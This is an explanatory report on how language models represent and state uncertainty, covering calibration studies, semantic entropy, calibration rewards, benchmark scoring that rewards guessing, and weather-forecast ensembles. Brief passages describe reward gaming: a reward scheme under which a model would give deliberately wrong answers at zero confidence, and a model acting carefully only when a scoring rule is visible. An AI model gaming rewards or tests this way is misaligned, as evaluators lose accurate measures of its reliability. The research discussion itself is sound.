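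*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested this explanation on three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. The base version and a version trained to imitate good responses had both learned with proper scoring rules, and were fairly well calibrated. The third version, which was also trained with direct preference optimisation, was significantly miscalibrated. This method trains on people's choices between answers without a separate reward model, and it does not use a proper scoring rule. Comparing versions of one model gives better evidence than comparing unrelated models, but the test covers only one model family.

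The paper measured calibration over the meanings of answers rather than their wording, and found that even base models with a billion weights or fewer were well calibrated. It proposes that a base model is calibrated when it can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will divide between the possible meanings. Writing out its reasoning first can disrupt this calibration, because the answer then depends on steps the model hasn't written yet.

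Sometimes the distortion is easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues also tested an assistant trained with human feedback, and its probabilities looked very miscalibrated. Temperature scaling with T = 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that a single temperature can't correct.

The chat format may be part of the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier work had tested instruction-tuned models only in conversations, so nobody knew how much the format contributed. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that such models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer.

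### Asking for a number

When a user asks a chatbot how confident it is, the reply is generated text, so "90%" need not match any probability inside the network. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that models stated in words with the confidence implied by their token probabilities. In base models, the two generally agreed more closely as size increased. In instruction-tuned models, they agreed less closely, and the token-based confidence of the larger ones was often close to 100%.

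Stated confidence can still be useful. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), Meyer, Rossi and colleagues asked two families of models 100 trivia questions and had them state a confidence with each answer. The stated confidence separated right from wrong answers very well, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94. Using each answer's agreement with three further answers to the same question as the measure of confidence gave AUROCs of only 0.77 and 0.79.

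These scores are based on only nine errors by one model and eight by the other. The stated confidence in the same answers also shifted by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points between equivalent ways of asking for it. With a threshold of 80% for accepting an answer, these shifts reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions.

Damani and colleagues got much worse results from a base model with 7 billion weights, whose stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right from wrong answers. A chatbot's stated confidence may therefore be informative or nearly worthless, and a user can't tell which without testing that model on similar questions.

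### Grouping answers by meaning

Asking a model the same question several times gives a measure of its uncertainty that doesn't depend on the confidence it reports. If the answers disagree, at least some of them are wrong. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a method that ignores differences in wording.

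The program collects several answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, which it checks with a language model or a specialised tool. It then computes the entropy of the groups, where p(C) is the share of the probability in group C:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(C) ln p(C)

Suppose a user asks where a little-known painter was born, and the model's five sampled answers are "Lyon", "She was born in Lyon", "Her birthplace was Lyon", "Marseille" and "She came from Marseille". Grouping the answers by meaning puts three under Lyon and two under Marseille, so the semantic entropy is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.67. Treating every wording as a separate answer would give ln 5, or 1.61.

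| Five differently worded answers | Entropy of wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All name Lyon | 1.61 | 0 |
| Three name Lyon, two name Marseille | 1.61 | 0.67 |
| Each names a different town | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| All name Marseille, which is wrong | 1.61 | 0 |

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy, using ten answers per question, on trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems. Across 30 combinations of task and model, it predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for the entropy of wordings. A classifier trained on the models' internal signals also scored 0.69, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different source than the test questions.

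The last row of the table shows a limit that they acknowledge. The method detects what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. It can't detect a mistake that the model repeats every time, for instance because it was common in the training data. In Meyer and colleagues' small test, all three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

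Grouping can also go wrong. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998", the program counted these as different answers, although the difference probably didn't matter. A product that used ten samples would also have to generate ten answers to each question and compare them.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the training instead. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model write an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

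R = c − (q − c)²

This is the usual reward for correctness minus the Brier loss. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the reported confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability.

Some proper scoring rules don't work here. The next table shows the expected reward when the model's best answer is right 60% of the time.

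| What the model does | Correctness only | Brier term only | Correctness plus Brier (RLCR) | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its best answer, confidence 100% | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 | Minus infinity |
| Gives its best answer, confidence 60% | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| Gives an answer it can tell is wrong, confidence 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correctness reward does not depend on the stated confidence. With the Brier term alone, a model's best strategy is to give a deliberately wrong answer and state zero confidence. This is also the best strategy if the log score replaces the Brier term in RLCR, because the log score's penalties have no limit and can outweigh the reward for a correct answer.

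Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They also tested it on six other question collections, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

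| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% |
| Correctness reward, second model for confidence | 63.0% | 7% | 53.9% | 24% |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% |

On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. On the other tasks, the correctness reward made calibration worse than in the base model, while RLCR roughly halved the base model's error to 21%, which is still large. Damani and colleagues also note that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

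The model was well calibrated on HotpotQA, but its AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones was only 0.69, so it gave many wrong answers as much confidence as right ones.

RLCR models write a passage about their uncertainty before giving their confidence as a number, which made their responses on HotpotQA more than twice as long as those of the model trained for correctness. But most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Prompting the correctness-trained model to write the same kind of passage reduced its calibration error only from 37% to 34%. The RLCR model without the passage had an error of 9%, and its responses were only slightly longer than the correctness-trained model's.

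### What models learn about their own accuracy

A low calibration error doesn't show what a model's confidence is based on. To investigate this, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. The training adjusted a small set of added weights and a probe, a simple formula that converts the network's internal signals into one number.

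They defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model assigns to the correct option. They compared it with output consistency, which is 1 minus the ratio of the entropy of the model's probabilities to the highest possible entropy. The two can differ greatly, as in this example with four options.

| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the correct option, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
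| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% on every option | 0.25 | 0 |

Before training, the confidence that the models stated as a written number had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics held out of the training set. These are different measures, so the gap between them doesn't show how much training would improve a chatbot's stated confidence.

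On medical questions, one model's trained confidence correlated more strongly with the consistency of its outputs (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It was far too confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, its confidence followed accuracy almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.84 for consistency.

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. The held-out arithmetic problems closely resembled the training problems, while the held-out medical topics, such as ophthalmology, were new. Results from models trained on arithmetic supported this explanation, since their confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic but followed consistency more closely on science and medicine. The same trend appeared when the researchers measured how much each test question resembled the nearest training questions.

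Consistency also appeared earlier in training. The researchers suggest that a model can use it for any question because it depends only on how concentrated the model's probabilities are. To predict accuracy directly, the model has to learn which kinds of question it gets right, and this knowledge doesn't carry over to unrelated subjects. That would also help explain why Kadavath and colleagues' predictors worked unevenly on new tasks.

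If this is right, training on calibration may not teach a model to detect the errors it makes consistently on unfamiliar topics. Semantic entropy also misses these errors. Detecting them would take outside information, such as a search, a second source or a record of past mistakes on similar questions.

The experiments used small models, compressed to fit on one chip, that answered without writing out any reasoning. Larger models or open-ended questions could give different results. The method isn't ready for use in a chatbot, because the networks could no longer answer the questions when the added weights were switched on.

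### What users see

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its token probabilities. For other models, access depends on the provider and can change. GPT-4's probabilities were unavailable when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but available by the time the paper was published in June 2024. The researchers had also developed a version of semantic entropy that needs only the text of the answers and counts how many fall in each group. It performed about as well, so a developer can measure disagreement without the probabilities.

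Someone using a chatbot normally sees one answer and has to judge its reliability from the wording. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published the first results of a test in which its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and that none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive political questions. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

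TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, gives examples. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, although the rate had changed to £9.95 in June 2025.

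Repeated sampling could reveal errors like the varying football answers, but a user who asks once sees only one answer. An outdated payment rate is harder to catch this way because a model that learned the old figure may give it every time. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, told reporters that answers came in the same confident tone whether they were right or out of date. He called this the real problem and urged companies to have their models check live official sources for facts that change.

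A separate study by the startup Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI said that the most professional-looking answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden errors. It graded the answers with its own AI model, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

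Users don't reliably correct for a misleading tone. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes Open Data Institute research that highlighted people's tendency to follow wrong advice from automated systems. People may miss signs of an error or assume the system's judgment is better than their own.

### When an agent should stop and ask

Some language models also act as agents, carrying out tasks such as editing files or sending messages. An agent can be unsure what the user wants even if it has every relevant fact. For example, if a user tells an agent to delete the old reports, there might be a 70% chance that "old" means more than a year old and a 30% chance that it means there is a newer version.

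Suppose an agent is 70% sure what an instruction means. If interrupting the user has a loss of 1 and deleting the wrong files has a loss of 50, acting on the likelier meaning has an expected loss of 0.3 × 50 = 15, so the agent should ask. If it were only moving the files to another folder, a mistake might have a loss of 2 and an expected loss of 0.6, so it should go ahead. This is Chow's rule for abstaining, except that the agent asks a question instead of refusing. The decision depends on the losses as well as the agent's confidence, which is the same in both cases.

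Training that rewards only finished tasks won't necessarily teach an agent to ask what an ambiguous request means. If no simulated user is there to reply, asking only uses up time, and the agent gets more reward by guessing the likelier meaning.

The example also fits poorly into the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The uncertainty seems aleatoric because more training data wouldn't reveal what this user meant, but it also seems epistemic because asking the user one question would settle it. In a 2025 position paper, Michael Kirchhof and colleagues argued that the usual definitions of the two contradict each other and lose their meaning in conversations with language-model agents. They proposed that researchers study uncertainty from incomplete requests, follow-up questions that reduce it, and ways to express doubt in words that convey more than a number.

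The older terms may still work once someone states what information is available, as Gruber and colleagues argued about the die roll. In a conversation, however, that information changes with every reply, and the agent can influence what it learns next. A designer would probably find it more useful to know whether asking the user, searching or neither would remove the doubt.

### How far the uncertainty gets

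For current chatbots, the answer to the first of the four questions is partly yes. Their token probabilities represent uncertainty, but they mix doubt about facts with doubt about wording, and they don't reveal errors that a model makes consistently. The answer to the second question changes during development. Developers train base models with a proper scoring rule for the next token, but post-training for preferred or correct answers doesn't reward calibrated probabilities. RLCR shows that a developer can add such a reward with little loss of accuracy, at least in a small model.

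People who use a chatbot mostly can't tell how reliable its answers are, because they get text whose tone may have little to do with its reliability. Developers can judge reliability better if they have token probabilities or can sample several answers to the same prompt.

The fourth depends on the software around the model. Farquhar and colleagues improved accuracy by refusing the questions with the highest semantic entropy. Damani and colleagues generated several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, which gave better results than a simple majority vote. A chatbot that gives its first answer does neither, even if its next four answers would all have been different.

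## Language-model benchmarks: how scoring rewards guessing

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use the scores to choose between versions of a model, and customers use them to choose between products. For language models, benchmarks help determine whether anyone scores a system on its uncertainty, which is the second of the four questions. Most popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know".

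In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that scoring that rewards guessing is a major reason why language models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods with confidence. An earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), opens with a typical case. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date on each of three attempts, and none was in autumn, when his birthday falls.

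### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Under binary grading, a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p points on average, while declining earns nothing. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever p is above zero. If a model gives random dates for a thousand birthdays it hasn't learned, it will get about three right and 997 wrong, for a score of about 3, while a model that declines to answer will score 0.

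OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, shows the effect with two of the company's models. The test was SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer, as in the last column, reverses the ranking. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

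### Errors that base models can't avoid

Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because base models make things up before anyone grades them. Kalai and colleagues prove that some of these errors would occur even if the training text contained no mistakes. They do this by comparing writing with the easier task of judging whether a given text is valid.

They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. In the judging task, half the texts come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and half are random picks from E. Any language model can do this task: it calls a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If err is the probability that the model writes an error and err(judging) is its error rate on the judging task, then

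err ≥ 2 × err(judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it classifies as valid and the total the training distribution gives them.

Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the model classifies every date as an error. Only the true date is misclassified, but it makes up half of the judging task, so the error rate there is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so both distributions assign zero probability there and δ is zero. By the theorem, the model must write a wrong date at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the time. Its actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

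The factor of two appears because valid texts and errors each make up half of the judging task. An error that the model wrongly classifies as valid adds 1/(2|E|) to the judging error, but it adds more than 1/|E| to the writing error, because the model gives it more probability than that. The argument is less direct for valid texts that the model wrongly rejects. If δ is small, the model puts about as much probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so the rest must be on errors.

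The bound is useful only when δ is small and there are many more errors than valid texts. Cross-entropy training tends to make δ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. The other condition fails for a yes-or-no question, which has one right answer and one wrong one, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the bound gives no information. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions, which also covers errors that come from a badly suited model. For example, language models of the 1980s often chose each word from the previous two alone. Such a model can't use a "she" or "he" earlier in the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". If the two cases are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

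### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the paper estimates that a base model's hallucination rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The estimate builds on a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many don't appear at all. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* argues that no model can do better than chance on these missing facts, because the training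 text contains nothing about the right answer and it is as if someone chose it at random after training had finished.

The full bound holds with a probability of at least 99% and subtracts some corrections:

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts that appear once, N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any of the questions. With s = 20%, 364 wrong dates and δ = 0, a million examples give a bound of only about 8%, while 100 million give 18%. The bound assumes that each answer is independent of all the others and that there is one way to write it. It also allows the training text to include "I don't know" as a valid response, so adding such responses to the text would not remove the problem.

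Real errors don't always follow this pattern. Websites and CVs repeat the titles of academic papers many times, so few should appear only once, yet language models have often invented references. These errors are consistent with a lower bound, but something else must cause them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles.

These theorems have limited bearing on finished chatbots. A program with a small database and a calculator, which answers "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. The theorem doesn't constrain it because its outputs don't resemble the training text, which makes its δ large. Calibration in this sense means matching the distribution of text, so a model can lose it by declining more often and still give honest confidence ratings. The earlier version of the paper states plainly that hallucinations are inevitable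 only for base models. Post-training could remove them, and the explanation for why it hasn't is based on incentives and lacks a comparable proof.

### Nine benchmarks out of ten

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined how common binary grading was on four leaderboards: HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of the ten benchmarks on these leaderboards had binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know".

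| Kind of task | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice or short answers | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH, MuSR, Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Mathematics | Omni-MATH, MATH | None |
| Following instructions | IFEval | None |
| Repairing software | SWE-bench | None |
| Realistic chats | WildBench | Some |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a response that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response that contains factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" would probably count as unhelpful and score below a partly invented answer. Several of these benchmarks use another language model as the grader, and such graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which further rewards bluffing.

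Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the researchers chose them for their influence. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same rule in four older tests, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. It adds that the incentive is strongest in multiple-choice tests, where even random guessing raises the expected score. When a model writes its own answer, a guess helps only if it has some chance of being right.

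Some tests do reward "I don't know", but often because it is the correct answer. In a test of social bias in the HELM collection, models are asked who probably planted a bomb, given only that a Christian and a Muslim ran from the scene. A careful reader can see that the text doesn't contain the answer. According to *I-CALM* (2026), a paper on encouraging models to abstain when their confidence is low, much of the research on abstention uses unanswerable or incomplete questions like this one. Such questions don't test whether a model can recognise that it doesn't know the answer to a question that has one.

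### Telling the model the penalty

One remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and no answer earns 0, then an answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is Chow's rule with a different scale of points.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answer only if confidence is above |
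|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the scoring rule, an approach they call an open rubric. Otherwise the model has to infer how cautious it should be, and a model that infers this wrongly scores badly regardless of its knowledge.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations* tests the idea on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the four penalties in the table. (The instructions for reproducing the paper's experiments list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) The paper also tests a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it returns the first. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know".

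In each cell below, the first number is the average score without this check and the second is the score with it.

| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
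| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The share of wrong answers equals accuracy, which is the score with no penalty, minus the score at a penalty of 1. When the rule was unstated, the check cut Grok 4's wrong answers from 47% to 15% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 28% to 9%, removing about two-thirds of those two models' errors. It also lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

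Subtracting a point for each wrong answer makes the check worthwhile for every model, even when the question doesn't mention the penalty, so most of the change in incentive comes from the penalty itself. Stating the penalty also helps because the models adjust to it. Without the check, Grok 4's score with the one-point penalty rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question stated the rule.

The gains in the column for a stated rule without a penalty are weaker evidence. Declining to answer gains nothing there, so the researchers replaced the check with one that picks the better of the two answers. The small gains show that a second attempt improves accuracy, but not whether reducing hallucinations lowers it.

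At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, although the question included the scoring rule. A negative score means that a model got fewer than 75% of the questions it chose to answer right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero, higher than all four models. The models nearly always declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough to avoid negative scores.

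Kalai and colleagues also reran OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini with a newer small model, which they call GPT-5-mini. When the models weren't told how answers would be scored, GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% of questions and wrong on 20.8%, while o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. When told that only correct answers counted and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points, but its error rate rose by 55.9 points. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

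### A leaderboard that subtracts wrong answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, scores models this way in its benchmark *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The benchmark, launched in October 2026, tests knowledge of business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and there is no penalty for declining to answer.

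On 1 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 68% of answers right, but its net score of 46 put it third, behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. The published figures imply that Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and about 5% wrong, and it declined or partially answered the rest.

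The choice between these two models depends on how bad a wrong answer is. The next table scores the same answers with other penalties, though the models might answer differently if the prompt stated the penalty.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 |

Fable 5.1 is better only if a wrong answer loses less than about half a point. A penalty that small could suit someone who is brainstorming or checks every answer, but not someone looking up drug doses.

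Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. It is easy to misread as the share of all questions that the model got wrong. The website Live in the Future reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% on the benchmark with a hallucination rate of 86%. The model was therefore wrong on 37% of all questions (86% of the remaining 43%). These figures predate version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy, so they aren't comparable with the newer scores.

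A model can get a perfect hallucination rate by never answering. On 1 November, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but was not among the top three on net score. Its net score was 46 or less, which at that hallucination rate implies that it got at most about 48% of the questions right.

### The calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, ranks models by accuracy with binary grading but also reports the calibration error of their stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues, who consulted the leaderboard in June 2025, report that every model had an accuracy below 30% and that most had a calibration error above 70%. Newer models have since scored higher on accuracy.

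They don't accept calibration error as a measure of hallucination. If a model gives every answer 0% confidence, its calibration error is zero when every answer is wrong and made up, and the worst possible when every answer is correct. They argue that users are often better off with no answer than with a doubtful one that carries a warning they may ignore.

This criticism is sound for a chatbot that talks to the public, but it matters less when software reads the confidence. A program can discard every answer with a stated confidence of 0%, so the model that is always wrong does no harm. The bigger weakness is that calibration error does not affect a model's ranking. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score would combine accuracy and calibration in one number.

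### Objections

Three of the paper's four authors are or were OpenAI employees, according to its statement of competing interests. OpenAI chooses its own training rewards, so it could penalise wrong answers in training regardless of how leaderboards score them. RLCR shows that a reward for calibrated confidence can work in a small model. Blaming public benchmarks shifts some of the responsibility away from the developer.

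The pressure from accuracy benchmarks is also not overwhelming, since OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though its SimpleQA accuracy was lower than o4-mini's. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues say that benchmark scores influence a developer's choice of data, architecture and algorithms. That is plausible, but their experiments use finished models and so do not test it. Nobody has published a comparison of two otherwise identical models, one selected for accuracy and the other for a score that penalizes wrong answers.

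Penalizing wrong answers can also produce a model that declines too much. At a penalty of 9, a model that declined every question would have outscored four of the best models available, despite being useless. Testing each model at several penalties, including zero, makes this harder to exploit, because a model that always declines scores nothing even when wrong answers aren't penalized. The evaluator still has to decide which penalties to use, since the harm from a wrong answer can range from a nuisance, as with an acronym, to a death, as with the load limit of a lift.

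A model may also respond to a penalty by declining more often, without applying the threshold that the penalty implies. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a paper on stated scoring rules in open language models, makes this distinction in its title. If the word "penalty" merely makes a model decline more often, it may skip questions it could have answered and still guess at others. The negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 show that the frontier models didn't reliably apply the threshold either.

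Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stated scoring rules may not carry over to ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot what a mistake would mean for them. A model could learn to be careful when it sees a scoring rule, keep guessing when it doesn't, and still get excellent benchmark results. To detect this, examiners would need to ask questions without a stated rule and score the answers by how much harm an error would do in that situation. But people would then have to agree on how harmful each error is, which is what stating the rule was meant to avoid.

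The three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" are also crude, because they don't cover an answer marked as probably right or a clarifying question. Web search reduces the number of questions a model can't answer, and according to OpenAI some models now score nearly 100% on simple tests such as SimpleQA. But when a search finds nothing, binary grading still rewards guessing.

### Has the scoring changed?

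Some developers and evaluators have begun to penalize wrong answers. Anthropic's early 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a net score that subtracts them, and RadLE 2.0 does something similar for radiology. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one, but don't specify by how much. Accuracy is still a common headline figure. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's November 2025 announcement of Gemini 3, which used accuracy on SimpleQA this way, although the test was not intended for that use.

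The clearest changes are in newer benchmarks. In addition to AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work built on tasks from Harvey, a legal software company. Version 1.1 checks each document against its sources and gives no credit to one that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This removes the reward for a polished document with an invented fact. But a model that can't find a fact still gets no credit for saying so and leaving the work unfinished, unless the rubric provides it.

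## Weather forecasting: where AI models had to produce probabilities

Weather forecasters have scored probability forecasts for decades, whereas few language-model benchmarks give credit for "I don't know". The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. When neural networks began to rival traditional forecasts in the early 2020s, they had to compete with systems that already produced uncertainty estimates.

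### Forecasting with an ensemble

A traditional forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather over the whole globe. A computer applies the equations of physics to calculate the weather a short time later, then repeats this step until the forecast reaches up to 15 days ahead. The starting estimate always contains errors, because instruments can't measure the air everywhere. These errors can grow quickly, so two almost identical starting estimates may lead to a storm in one forecast and sunshine in the other.

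Since the early 1990s, forecasting centres have therefore run their models many times from slightly different starting points. They call the set of forecasts an ensemble and each forecast a member. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs 50 such members. It also adds random disturbances to the calculations themselves, because the model only approximates the atmosphere (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024, *AIFS-CRPS*). If 15 of the 50 members predict more than 10 mm of rain for a town, the forecast probability of that much rain is 30%.

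Forecasters then check the ensemble against what happened. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes two standard checks. The first compares the spread of the members with the error of their average. If the members are typically 1°C from their average, but the average is typically 2°C from the truth, the ensemble is under-dispersive, or overconfident. For the second, forecasters sort the members from coldest to warmest and record where the outcome falls among them. With 50 members there are 51 places, and in a good ensemble the outcome is equally likely to fall in each. It should lie outside the range of the members on about 2 days in 51, or 4%. If it does so on 20% of days, the members are too similar.

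Many users of these forecasts base their decisions on probabilities. In a model from 1952, preparing for an event has a fixed cost, and being caught unprepared causes a larger loss. To minimize expected loss, users should prepare whenever the probability exceeds the cost divided by the loss. Price and colleagues give the example of a cyclone that would cause an unprepared town a loss 100 times the cost of preparing, so the threshold is 1%. If one forecast in an ensemble of 50 shows the cyclone hitting the town, the implied probability is 2%, which is enough to justify preparing. A single forecast would probably show the cyclone going somewhere else.

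### Why the first AI models forecast averages

*GraphCast* (2022) introduced a Google DeepMind network of the same name, trained on reconstructions of past weather called reanalysis data. The network produced a 10-day global forecast in under a minute and was more accurate than the best traditional single forecast on 90% of 1,380 targets. Each target was a combination of a quantity such as temperature, a height in the atmosphere and a lead time (how far ahead the forecast is).

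Developers trained GraphCast and most of its early rivals to minimise squared error, which favours forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm is equally likely to bring a town 0 or 10 mm of rain. Forecasting either 0 or 10 mm gives an average squared error of 50, while forecasting 5 mm gives 25. The network therefore learns to forecast 5 mm, even though that amount never falls.

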